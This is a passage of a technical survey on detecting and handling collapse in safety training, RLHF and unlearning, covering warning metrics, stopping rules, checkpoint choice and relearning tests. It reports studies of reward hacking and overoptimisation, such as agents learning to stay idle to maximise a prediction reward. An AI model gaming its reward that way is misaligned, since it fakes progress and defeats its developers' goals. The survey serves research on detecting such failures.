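**Near-miss prompts** are harmless but resemble the targets in subject, wording or sentence form. When the target is the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues ask about the shuttle's earlier flights, the ocean trench Challenger Deep, and how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Such questions can reveal damage that reworded training questions miss. After NPO training on a simpler dataset, accuracy on reworded versions of the retained training questions rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, but accuracy on other facts about the shuttle fell from 44% to 16%. For safety training that teaches refusal, the near misses should be harmless requests that sound dangerous.

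Running a model on everyday instructions tests for global collapse. Peleg and colleagues measured repetition on 500 such prompts and found damage that MMLU scores did not show. Detecting rare collapse takes many prompts. A model that collapses on 1% of prompts has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent prompts without a failure.

Tests for collapse should include long outputs, because a short answer can end before a loop begins. If a model has a 1% chance of entering a permanent loop at each sentence, 3% of its answers will be looping after three sentences and 39% after fifty. *CRISP* (2025), a study of removing concepts from models, checks fluency on continuations of at most 50 tokens, and Peleg and colleagues use the same limit for their gibberish test. Their repetition test allows up to 1,000 tokens, but they checked their gibberish judge against human judgments only on short answers.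 Developers should also record where the collapse starts, as the speech study does.

Sampling several answers to each prompt helps detect occasional collapse, which a single answer can miss. If a model collapses in 5% of its answers to a prompt, one random sample has a 5% chance of showing it and twenty have a 64% chance. These figures are calculated from probability, and the studies discussed here do not establish how many samples are enough. Random sampling is also closer to normal use than always choosing the most likely token, which gives repeatable results but makes even healthy models loop. The original model should answer under the same settings for comparison.

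Detecting collapse in several languages has the least support. Peleg and colleagues tested a set of unusual prompts that included French and Spanish questions. The set raised the rate of remembered facts by at most two percentage points, but that result concerns leaks rather than collapse. The tests for collapse may fail outside English. Word counts need a way to divide Chinese or Thai text into words, and a classifier trained on English may misclassify good French as noise. Native speakers should therefore check a sample of the results in each language before developers rely on the automated rate.

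## Warning signs during training

Testing a checkpoint's answers takes time, so developers do it only occasionally. The training program records several metrics at every step, and some can change before the answers visibly deteriorate. Most of the evidence on how early this happens comes from capability training, in which models learn to use a search engine or carry out household tasks, rather than from safety training.

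### Thresholds from practice

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the most concrete thresholds. It reports that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks.

| Logged quantity | Warning |
|---|---|
| Entropy | below 0.10 for about ten steps in a row |
| KL divergence from the reference model | a sudden rise, or a value above about 0.5 |
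| Size of the gradient | spikes (a common cap is 1.0) |
| Spread of rewards within a group of answers | falls towards zero |
| Number of turns a search agent takes | above 1.5 times its usual level |
| Median answer length | climbs while correctness stays flat |
| Reward and an independent judge's score | the reward holds or rises while the judge's score falls |

These thresholds are based on experience rather than experiments. They come from runs in which a program checked the answers, and Verma calls them starting points. Thresholds drawn from failed runs also do not show how often healthy runs cross them.

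### Two collapses to compare them with

Two studies logged enough data to check some of these warning signs. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The models received a reward for finishing a task and a small additional reward for accurately predicting their next observation. They learned to stay where nothing changed. Prediction accuracy reached 100%, task success fell to zero, and every episode ran to the 50-step limit. One collapsed model repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy one.

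In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model research a question and write yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. The reward was the share of these criteria that a judge model found satisfied. After each round of training, the new model wrote the criteria for the next one. The researchers kept training a 30-billion-parameter model past its best round to see how it would fail.

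| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on separate research tasks | 50.8 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 22.7 | unusable |
| Average training reward | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Lowest entropy | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Final entropy | 0.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| Highest KL divergence | 0.310 | 0.094 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.742 |
| Final KL divergence | 0.310 | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
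| Gradient size late in the round | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.004 |
| Polarisation | 0.096 | 0.054 | 0.195 | 0.249 | 0.767 |

In round four the model wrote grammatical text that had little to do with the question. Round five never produced a usable checkpoint.

### Entropy

Entropy falls steadily before many collapses, because training on successful answers concentrates probability on them. In one of Verma's search agents, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped improving even though nothing crashed.

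Entropy can also dip in runs that don't collapse, and Wang describes three. It reached 0.095 in a run that was succeeding, 0.094 in one whose prediction accuracy was falling, and 0.04 in a third just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. All three values are below Verma's floor of 0.10, so the floor would have raised false alarms if the dips lasted ten steps.

The floor would also have missed the failure that Mei and colleagues observed, since entropy never fell below 0.62 after the first round. They suggest treating any entropy under 0.70 as a sign that the criteria have become too narrow. According to the table, this check would have raised an alarm in every round except the fourth, when the model's score fell by more than half.

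Entropy can also rise again after a collapse, even if the model does not recover. In Wang's failed runs, it rose to between 0.39 and 0.52 while success stayed at zero. A developer who looked only at the latest entropy value could mistake a collapsed model for a healthy one.

### KL divergence

Verma associates a sudden rise in KL divergence with instability or with a model exploiting its reward. But useful learning also raises KL divergence. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, the healthy first round ended with a higher KL divergence than any later round.

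After that, the final KL divergence fell from round to round even as the model got worse. The researchers measured KL from each round's starting checkpoint, which was the end of the previous round, so the figure left out earlier drift. During round five, KL jumped to 0.742, but the KL penalty then pulled the broken model back towards that round's starting point, and the round ended at 0.055, the lowest final value. The jump exceeded Verma's limit of 0.5, but training was already failing by then. In round four, KL never rose above 0.082.

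Developers can avoid part of this problem by also measuring KL from the original model and recording its peak. They need to know whether the KL is averaged or summed, because Mei and colleagues average it over the tokens of an answer, whereas other programs add it up. An average of 0.5 per token is a total of 100 for a 200-token answer, so a threshold set for one measure can't be used for the other.

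### Reward spread and gradient size

When all the rewards in a GRPO group are equal, the model stops learning from that group. This can happen because the model keeps giving the same answer, or because the prompt is so easy or so hard that every attempt gets the same reward. If entropy stays steady while the differences in reward disappear, the prompts are the more likely cause.

A very small spread in a group's rewards can do more harm than no spread. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 0, 0.01, 0 and 0.01 produce the same update as rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. In Wang's experiment, when every attempt at a task failed, differences in the small prediction reward could dominate the update. Reducing that reward tenfold barely changed the size of the normalised values, and the model still collapsed. When Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the model finished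 with a 51.6% success rate, about the same as without the prediction reward.

The share of groups in which every attempt fails was useful to log. In one run with groups of eight, it rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.00, whereas in healthy runs it fell to about 0.25. The rise began before the success rate reached zero, but the share didn't settle at 1.00 until around that point.

The size of the gradient gave little warning in Mei and colleagues' experiment. It was almost the same in rounds three and four, then fell to nearly zero after one extreme update at step 20 of round five. A small gradient can also mean a model has finished learning. Mei and colleagues attribute the vanishing gradient to nearly identical answers, but the final entropy was 1.27, close to the highest of any round, so the model may instead have written varied nonsense that always scored zero.

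### Length and format

Before a collapse, answers may become much longer or much shorter. In Verma's failed search-agent runs, the number of turns per question jumped about 15 steps before the reward fell. Wang's agents ran to the maximum episode length. But when Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict observations using an ordinary prediction loss instead of a reward, two of three runs collapsed. In one of them, the text written at each step shrank from 179 tokens to 36, which an alarm set only for increasing length would miss.

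Length also changes for reasons other than collapse. Harder questions need longer answers, and a model that correctly learns to refuse dangerous requests will write shorter ones. If training averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, a model may also pad correct answers, which is wasteful.

Verma lists a rising rate of badly formatted output as another early sign. But good formatting doesn't rule out collapse. Wang's collapsed model took invalid actions 0.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the healthy one.

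### Reward compared with an independent score

A growing gap between the training reward and an independent measure of quality is the most direct sign that a model is exploiting its reward. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, the reward doubled between rounds one and three while the score on separate tasks hardly moved. In round four the reward rose again and the score collapsed. The flat score in rounds two and three was a possible warning, but the same pattern appears when training improves something that the separate tasks do not measure.

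Some failures do not produce a gap between reward and answer quality. When Mei and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, both fell.

The independent score also has to be precise enough to detect a real decline. With 36 questions, the 95% margin of error around a score of 50% is about 16 percentage points, and with 500 questions it is 4.4. Wang's training checks used 32 games and measured a 32.8% success rate for an 8-billion-parameter model that had not collapsed. A later test on 140 games measured 45.0%. A developer relying on the smaller check might have seen a decline that was mostly noise.

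### A rule that combines three signals

Because entropy alone raised false alarms, Wang required three conditions, which could arise at different times during a run:

- entropy has declined
- prediction accuracy has reached at least 95%
- episode length has reached at least 95% of the maximum

Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, froze the rule in 2026, and applied it once to fourteen other runs. Three of these had collapsed because of the prediction reward, and the rule raised an alarm 73, 53 and 13 steps before they did. It also raised an alarm on one of the eleven runs that had looked healthy during training. That run later scored 38.6% in a larger test, compared with 42.9% for the matching run without the prediction reward, so the alarm may have detected real but mild damage.

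Both rates are uncertain because there were few runs. With three detections out of three, the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to about 29%. With one false alarm in eleven healthy runs, the interval for the false-alarm rate extends up to about 41%. Two of those eleven runs had helped inspire the rule. Excluding them leaves one false alarm in nine runs and raises the upper limit to 48%.

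Even these intervals assume that future runs resemble the tested ones. All three collapses occurred in the same model, on the same task and with the same kind of reward, and the runs differed only in group size or the weight of the prediction reward. Wang never applied the rule to five collapses that finished later, including two on a shopping task. The rule also cannot detect the collapses described above at 8 billion parameters, because their episodes did not reach the maximum length. A safety-training run would usually have no prediction accuracy to monitor, and a rule that used a substitute measure would need its own test.

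The lead times may overstate how long a developer has to act. Wang measured them from the warning to the point where success fell to 6.5% or less and never recovered. In the main run with the 4-billion-parameter model, success began to fall about 40 steps before it reached zero. If the run with the 13-step warning declined at a similar pace, its warning came after the decline had started. None of the changes Wang tried after that point, such as gradually removing the prediction reward, rescued a model.

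### Polarisation

Mei and colleagues define polarisation as the share of answers whose reward is either 0 or at least 0.99. In their experiment, the reward is the fraction of criteria an answer meets, so most rewards normally fall between those values. Polarisation rises when the criteria no longer separate better answers from worse ones.

On the 30-billion-parameter model, polarisation rose from 0.054 in round two to 0.195 in round three, while the score on separate tasks was still 51.1. The score collapsed in round four, so the warning came a full round ahead. Mei and colleagues propose stopping when polarisation in round *n* satisfies

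*P*ₙ > max(0.15, 2*P*ₙ₋₁)

In round three the limit was 0.15 and the rule raised an alarm. Because the limit depends on the previous round, a developer who ignored that alarm would not have received another in round four, when polarisation was 0.249, below the new limit of 0.39.

The evidence for the rule is limited. Mei and colleagues checked it only in retrospect, on two models. They report that it also raises an alarm in round three for the 14-billion-parameter model, but their own figures contradict this. Polarisation in that model rose 2.4-fold, from 0.026 to about 0.06, far below the threshold of 0.15. Polarisation increased before or during both declines, but the published threshold would have detected only one.

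Polarisation can also change for reasons unrelated to collapse. If an answer has an even chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria, it scores 0 or 1 only 0.2% of the time. With three criteria, it does so 25% of the time. Switching to shorter lists of criteria would therefore raise polarisation and look like a warning sign. Polarisation would also rise if the model really learned to meet every criterion. If the reward is pass or fail, polarisation is always 1, so it can't help detect collapse.

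### A detector for reward overoptimisation

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an older detector that is closer to safety training. It uses a reward model that compresses each answer into a short vector and computes the reward from that vector. The model is trained to keep information that predicts human preferences in the vector and to discard other information about the answer. When answers from before and after RLHF were compared, most of the overoptimised answers had vectors far from those of the original answers.

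Their Cluster Separation Index turns this into one number. The program groups the vectors of the current model's answers into clusters *C*ᵢ and finds the centre of each. It then measures the distance *d*ᵢ from each centre to the nearest answer from the model before RLHF, and adds up

CSI = Σᵢ |*C*ᵢ| *d*ᵢ

where |*C*ᵢ| is the number of answers in the cluster. If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 20, it rises to 245.

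Miao and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on human preferences about both helpful and harmless answers. They had GPT-4 flag overoptimised answers by looking for excessive caution, failure to follow the request, and a lot of repetitive or meaningless text. Excessive caution and repetitive or meaningless text are both forms of collapse that matter in safety training. The answers GPT-4 flagged tended to be outliers on both helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

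In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index on helpfulness prompts jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Outliers appeared at the same time, so the jump is evidence that the index can detect them quickly, but not that it can give advance warning. Miao and colleagues acknowledge some delay. The method also needs new answers to a set of test prompts each time.

Developers can use the index to monitor a model trained against a different reward model, but the vectors must come from a reward model with this kind of compression, because in others outliers were only weakly related to overoptimisation. A large distance can also reflect a change the developers intended. For example, a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests for the first time might form a new cluster far from its old answers.

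### KL divergence in unlearning

In unlearning, KL divergence on the forget set has to rise at first, because the model should stop giving its old answers. It should then level off. Zhang and colleagues found that it did with NPO but not with gradient ascent.

A plausible wrong answer produces a moderate KL divergence, while a very high one means that the unlearned model is writing text the original model would almost never have written. For example, if the unlearned model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong name that the original gave a 1% chance, the divergence at that token is about 4.6. If it instead puts that probability on a word that the original gave a one-in-a-billion chance, the divergence is about 20.7.

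A flat curve does not prove that the model is healthy, because drift can also slow when the learning rate falls, as it did after the first pass through the data in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Developers should therefore also track KL on questions that unlearning should not affect, and look for the cause of even a moderate rise. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget 5% of the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset, its KL from the original model rose rapidly on questions about the real world before it began to write gibberish. This suggests that KL could give an early warning in unlearning, but they did not test it as an alarm or set a threshold.

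## Rules for when to stop and which checkpoint to keep

Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best time to stop gradient ascent, though their tests may have missed some good stopping points. They tested the model after every step when removing 1% of the TOFU authors, but only once per pass through the forget set when removing 5% or 10%. At 5%, a pass takes about six steps, so a brief peak could fall between two tests.

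They also judged success by comparing the result with a retrained model. A developer who had such a model would simply release it, so a practical stopping rule has to rely on other measurements.

### Fixed budgets and limits on lost utility

The simplest rule is to train for a fixed number of passes over the forget set. Zhang and colleagues used ten, which took 10 to 20 steps when they removed 1% of the authors and about 125 steps when they removed 10%. The same number of passes therefore allows very different amounts of drift, and a number that works for one forget set may ruin the model when used with another.

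Developers can instead stop when the model has lost a set amount of ability, but this works only if the test detects the loss. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen unlearning methods on Llama models of three sizes. With GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, the 8-billion-parameter model's utility collapsed, but its MMLU score fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%. A rule allowing a two-point loss on MMLU would have passed this model.

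*How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) builds the limit into each training step. One variant of its method, HAMU, looks for the step that raises the forget loss most while still lowering the retain loss by a set amount. The calculation assumes that the loss changes linearly within each step. On Llama-2-7B, the retain loss rose slightly anyway, and fell as required only after the researchers lowered the learning rate. Developers who use such a formula therefore still need to measure the actual loss.

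### A separate limit for each example

Some forgotten answers are easier to guess than others, so one limit cannot suit every example. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares the loss on each unwanted answer with the loss on a plausible substitute. GPT-4o writes the substitutes after seeing how a model without the knowledge answered similar questions. For an invented author who writes French literature, a model never trained on this fact guessed the genre as "Alternate History", and GPT-4o's substitute was "Science Fiction".

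Their method, EGUP, adds a penalty once the loss on the unwanted answer exceeds the loss on the substitute:

penalty = μ × max(0, loss on the unwanted answer − loss on the substitute)

This follows the paper's explanation. Its printed algorithm reverses the inequality, which would penalise answers that the model has not yet forgotten.

The penalty resists further forgetting but does not end training. If gradient ascent raises the loss with a weight of 1 and μ is 0.5, the loss keeps rising beyond the limit, but half as strongly. The penalty also shrinks when the substitute answer's loss rises, so unless the program holds that loss fixed, training can satisfy the limit by making both answers unlikely.

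The table gives retained performance without EGUP and then with it. The TOFU results are for Llama-2-7B.

| | TOFU, 10% | MUSE news | MUSE books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 35.4 | 56.8 / 55.8 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.53 / 0.62 | 22.4 / 0 | 19.1 / 13.0 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.56 / 0.63 | 37.5 / 46.5 | 43.9 / 38.8 |

EGUP often helped, but one model that had kept some of its knowledge lost all of it. On the TOFU task, adding EGUP to NPO with a retain loss raised forget quality from practically zero to 0.34. Zhang and colleagues had passed 0.05 with the same two losses but without EGUP, so part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline. EGUP also weights each example according to its similarity to the retained data. When Liu and colleagues tested EGUP's penalty without these weights, it protected retained answers but did little for forgetting.

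The limit did not always prevent excessive forgetting either. MUSE includes a privacy score that is 0 for a retrained model. On the news task, the score was −99.8 before unlearning and −97.8 after NPO with a retain loss. With EGUP it went past 0 to 83.2, which suggests that the unwanted articles had become less likely than text the model had never trained on. In Liu and colleagues' 5% run, the penalty rose at the same time as the retain loss, around step 18, although they call it an early warning.

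### Stopping when the gradients conflict

The main variant of HAMU requires each step to raise the forget loss by at least *Q*, using a step no longer than *R*. Let *g*_f and *g*_r be the gradients of the prediction loss on the forget set and the retain set. Unlearning should raise the first loss and lower the second, so the two aims conflict when the gradients point in similar directions. Training stops when

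*g*_f · *g*_r > √(‖*g*_f‖²‖*g*_r‖² − *Q*²‖*g*_r‖²/*R*²)

Beyond this limit, to a first approximation, no permitted step can raise the forget loss by *Q* without also raising the retain loss. With the researchers' usual settings and both gradients at their maximum length of 1, the limit is 0.87, which corresponds to an angle of 30° between the gradients. A step must lie within 60° of *g*_f to raise the forget loss by *Q* and at least 90° from *g*_r to avoid raising the retain loss, so the gradients must be at least 30° apart.

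Chen, Niu and colleagues tested the stopping rule on a small image classifier over 25 passes. The conflict grew as unlearning continued, and the rule ended training at about the point when further steps began to do harm. In one case it triggered slightly late, so they suggest stopping a little before the limit. Their main results on Llama-2-7B compare HAMU with other methods but do not test the stopping rule.

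The stopping condition does not depend on how much the model has already forgotten, so it can end training too early. A single unusual batch can also end the run, because each gradient comes from a small batch of examples.

### Training more layers until the model forgets enough

FOM-UL, the method in *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026), starts with a small change to the model and enlarges it only if necessary. For each layer, it divides the size of the forget-loss gradient by the size of the retain-loss gradient. It trains the layers with the highest ratios and then measures forgetting. If the model misses the forgetting target, FOM-UL adds the next layer and trains again. It stops when the model meets the target, when forgetting no longer improves, or after a maximum number of passes.

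On Llama-3.2-1B, overlap with the exact wording of the unwanted text fell from 0.58 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score on retained questions stayed at 0.29. The paper's example target is an overlap below 0.05, which this run apparently did not reach. That target may also be too strict. Retrained models in Liu and colleagues' tests scored 0.21 on news and 0.14 on the Harry Potter books by a similar measure, because some wording is predictable. A developer who insists on 0.05 would push the model further than correct unlearning requires.

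A collapsed model would meet the target easily. FOM-UL measures utility as well, but the decision to add a layer depends only on forgetting.

### Sudden changes in KL or reward

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use a stopping rule to abandon weak trials while searching for good training settings. A trial ends if one of these conditions holds for five steps in a row:

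- KL divergence grows by more than 15%
- the training reward falls by more than 10%
- the training reward stays at zero

Five steps at these rates double the KL divergence or cut the reward by about 41%. The rule requires five such steps in a row, so one noisy step cannot end a trial.

A 48-hour search that used the rule found settings that gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of 88.2% on school mathematics problems, compared with 86.4% without the rule. Abandoning trials saved time that the search could spend on better ones. The comparison does not show whether the abandoned trials were collapsing, and none of the tasks was safety training.

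Percentage limits are unreliable early in training, when KL divergence is close to zero. If the divergence grows by a harmless 0.001 at every step, the increases from the second step onwards are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%, and the rule ends the trial at step six. Growth of 10% per step never triggers the rule, even though it multiplies the divergence by 117 over 50 steps. A developer could fix both problems by ignoring the first steps and adding an absolute limit. The reward conditions have a more serious weakness for RLHF, because the learned reward keeps rising during overoptimisation.

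### When stopping earlier does not help

Stopping rules can work only if the model is good enough at some point in the run. Yin and colleagues found a case where it apparently never was. They took unlearned models and trained them for another 80 steps to suppress the unwanted answers more firmly. They then measured the margin (the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely alternative) where the model is least certain. On the forget set, the retrained 1-billion-parameter model's margin averaged about −4.

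They then tried shorter runs of 20 and 40 steps, and runs that stopped once the margin was 2, 5 or 10 below the retrained model's. The table shows utility on TOFU after each run. SimNPO and CRNPO are variants of NPO, and UNDIAL trains a model on an altered version of its own predictions.

| | GradDiff | NPO | SimNPO | CRNPO | UNDIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 80 steps | 0.109 | 0.211 | 0.179 | 0.040 | 0.207 |
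| 20 steps | 0.000 | 0.138 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.151 |
| 40 steps | 0.000 | 0.130 | 0.032 | 0.058 | 0.229 |
| Margin 2 below | 0.000 | 0.183 | 0.079 | 0.076 | 0.233 |
| Margin 5 below | 0.000 | 0.236 | 0.002 | 0.091 | 0.197 |
| Margin 10 below | 0.000 | 0.212 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.232 |
| 80 steps, stronger KL penalty | 0.221 | 0.198 | 0.163 | 0.092 | 0.198 |

GradDiff's utility was 0.000 in all five early-stopping cases, worse than after the full run. The score is a harmonic mean of nine measurements, so a single result near zero pulls it close to zero, and the model may have kept some abilities. But the damage had clearly happened by step 20. Even after the full run, the model answered one question about an author it had been trained to forget with a string of question marks and apostrophes.

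A stronger KL penalty on unrelated instructions doubled GradDiff's utility without stopping training early. Yin and colleagues conclude that the training was misdirected rather than too long, a problem that stopping earlier cannot fix. They also argue that longer training with the original unlearning losses would not have solved the problem. Before the extra steps, the margin was still above the retrained model's in 41 of 42 cases across the fourteen methods. The exception was the collapsed 8-billion-parameter GradDiff model.

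The result comes from one extra stage of training on a 1-billion-parameter model, so early stopping may still help in other settings. Four of the five early stops improved CRNPO's utility and three improved UNDIAL's, but all five reduced SimNPO's.

### Applying two conditions to a training log

Yin and colleagues' margin stop had a target for forgetting but none for ability, and they say a target that includes ability is missing. A rule for choosing a checkpoint should therefore require both that the model has forgotten enough and that it has not breached any limit on coherence or utility.

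The log below is invented. Before training, the developer decides that the model may recall at most 15% of the unwanted facts, since a model that had never trained on them would guess about 10% of them correctly. At most 3% of the answers to any group of prompts may be gibberish, and the model must still answer at least 76% of retained questions correctly.

| Step | Unwanted facts recalled | Gibberish in the worst group | Retained questions correct | Result |
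|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 92% | 1% | 80% | |
| 10 | 71% | 1% | 80% | too little forgetting |
| 20 | 38% | 1% | 79% | too little forgetting |
| 30 | 14% | 2% | 78% | passes |
| 40 | 9% | 3% | 77% | passes |
| 50 | 4% | 11% | 76% | incoherent |
| 60 | 0% | 64% | 41% | incoherent, utility too low |

The developer should keep the checkpoint from step 30. Its recall is already low enough, and step 40 loses some coherence and utility through unnecessary further forgetting. Choosing the lowest recall would select the collapsed model at step 60, and choosing the highest utility would select step 10, which still recalls most of the facts. Without the coherence limit, step 50 would also pass.

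The measured rates are uncertain. If the worst group contains 300 answers, a measured gibberish rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate above 4%. The developer should therefore test the step 30 checkpoint on more prompts before releasing it.

Suppose a second invented run recalls 45% of the facts at step 20, with coherence and utility still within their limits. At step 30 it recalls 27%, but 9% of its answers are gibberish, and coherence and utility both worsen from there, so no checkpoint passes. Saving more checkpoints between steps 20 and 30 would not help if recall falls steadily, because it is still far above 15% when the model becomes incoherent. The developer has to return to the original model and change the method, for instance by adding a retain loss, a stronger KL penalty or harmless examples that resemble the forget set.

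In Zhang and colleagues' gradient-ascent runs to forget 5% and 10% of the authors, no tested checkpoint forgot well enough to meet the first condition.

### Going back or repairing the model

A developer can return to an earlier checkpoint only if the training program saved it. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so saving every step requires a lot of storage. Methods that change few parameters require much less. FOM-UL changes about 7 million parameters in Llama-2-7B, or 14 megabytes per checkpoint. Saved checkpoints also help when nothing has collapsed. In the search for reinforcement-learning settings, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 84.8% when Chen, Xiao and colleagues had to restart promising trials instead of resuming them. Removing the stopping rule reduced accuracy by less.

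Restoring an earlier checkpoint undoes the damage but doesn't fix what caused it. When Huang and colleagues returned to their best mathematics checkpoint and resumed training without a KL penalty, accuracy immediately fell again.

The alternative is to train the collapsed model until it recovers, but the evidence that this works is poor. In the SEAM experiments, even long retraining hardly improved a collapsed model. Yin and colleagues' extra training raised the utility of a model unlearned with PDU from 0.000 to 0.127. It lowered utility for the other thirteen methods, and RMU's fell from 0.571 to 0.000. The scores before and after the extra training come from different evaluation programs, but the researchers still counted one gain and thirteen losses when they used one program throughout.

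Some drops are temporary, as in the Partial Model Collapse experiments. If a developer has enough computing time, it makes sense to continue training for a while after a first breach, keep saving checkpoints and choose among them afterwards. Any model that recovers has to pass both conditions again, because the training that restores its abilities may also restore what it was meant to unlearn.

### Choosing on one set of questions and reporting on another

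Testing many checkpoints and reporting the best score exaggerates the result. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high.

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison shows each method at the pass where its forget quality peaked. This makes methods with a short peak look better than they would in practice, because a developer without a retrained model could not have located the peak. The choice probably helped gradient ascent more than NPO, whose forget quality stayed on a plateau, so it does not undermine their conclusion that NPO works better. Ranjan and colleagues use the same forgetting scores to decide when to stop and to report the outcome, so their figures may be somewhat optimistic.

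Developers can avoid the problem by dividing the test questions into two sets before training. They use the first set to choose a checkpoint, then test only that checkpoint on the second. Different wordings of the same question belong in the same set, because otherwise the final test partly repeats the first.

A small forget set leaves too few questions for a precise final test. The 1% task in TOFU has 40 questions. If 20 of them are in the final set, the 95% margin of error around a score of 50% is about 22 percentage points, so the developer would need to write more questions about the same fictional authors. If the chosen checkpoint fails the final test, the developer also needs new questions before testing another checkpoint, because reusing the old ones to choose again would bring back the selection bias.

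## Whether a collapsed model still holds what was removed

A model that writes only "always always" cannot reveal private data, but it may still hold the data in its parameters. Researchers check this with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model briefly and measure how much of the removed knowledge or behaviour comes back.

### Four outcomes of unlearning

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcomes of unlearning by two properties. Forgetting is catastrophic if performance drops sharply on the retain set as well as the forget set. It is reversible if relearning restores performance on the forget set almost to its original level. The table gives an example of each outcome from Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the forget set was 78.9% before unlearning.

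| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Gradient ascent, low learning rate: 9.1%, then 80.0% after relearning | Gradient ascent, high learning rate: 0%, then 2.1% after relearning |
| Not catastrophic | UNDIAL, low learning rate: 46.5%, then 79.5% after relearning | WAGLE: 37.8%, then 46.9% after relearning |

The bottom right cell is the goal of unlearning, but it has the weakest evidence. WAGLE applies gradient ascent and a retain loss only to the most influential parameters. Xu and colleagues retrained the resulting model on retained data alone, using half as much data as in their usual test. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. WAGLE also lowered accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 55.9%, so the damage was not well confined. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

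### Two collapsed models that look alike

In the main experiment, the researchers used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests. They then had each model relearn the whole forget set. The two runs in the table differ only in learning rate.

| | Original | 5 × 10⁻⁶, unlearned | 5 × 10⁻⁶, relearned | 3 × 10⁻⁵, unlearned | 3 × 10⁻⁵, relearned |
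|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set accuracy | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Retain set accuracy | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| School mathematics | 39.6% | 0.0% | 39.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Commonsense questions (chance is 20%) | 73.1% | 19.6% | 70.2% | 19.3% | 19.7% |
| Perplexity on the forget set | 3.8 | ∞ | 3.7 | ∞ | 137,000 |
| Perplexity on the retain set | 7.8 | ∞ | 7.8 | ∞ | 758,000 |

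Before relearning, both models solve no mathematics problems, score at chance on the commonsense questions and assign extremely low probability to ordinary text. They differ only in their forget-set scores, 9.1% and 0%. This difference does not reliably show whether a model still holds what was removed, because a third model, unlearned at 6 × 10⁻⁶, also scored 0% and returned to about 78% after relearning.

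The safe range of learning rates depends on the model and the task. When Xu and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B unlearn mathematics problems at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 80.1% to zero after six unlearning requests, and relearning brought it back to 77.8%. After 100 requests at the same rate, relearning restored nothing, although Yi-6B had recovered from the same number of requests.

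The failure to recover at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ may exaggerate how much was lost, because relearning also harmed models that unlearning had barely damaged. In a shorter run at this rate, with six requests and a retain loss, Yi-6B still scored 77.0% on the forget set after unlearning. Relearning lowered this to 61.6% and cut its score on school mathematics from 37.8% to 7.3%. If relearning used the same high learning rate as unlearning, it may have caused damage itself, and a lower rate might have recovered more. Still, some collapses are hard to undo, as in the SEAM experiments.

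### Measuring the change in activations

Xu and colleagues looked for a measurement that could tell the two collapsed models apart before relearning. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. For each layer, they took the two leading directions in the original model and measured how far the average activation had moved along each. The mean PCA distance over *L* layers is

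*D* = (1/*L*) Σ √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are a layer's shifts along the two directions. A layer whose average activation moves by 3 along the first direction and 4 along the second contributes a distance of 5.

On the forget set, relearning reduced the distance from 11.5 to 1.4 for the recoverable model and from 133 to 105 for the other. On the retain set, the distances before relearning were 8.8 and 121, so the models' processing of retained text had shifted almost as much as their processing of the unwanted text.

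These figures are averages over four random seeds. The 95% intervals are wide, from 1.7 to 21.4 for the recoverable model and from 60 to 206 for the other, but they do not overlap, which is evidence that the two settings differ. However, results from other models rule out a general threshold.

| Model and unlearning method | PCA distance before relearning | Forget set accuracy before relearning | After relearning |
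|---|---|---|---|
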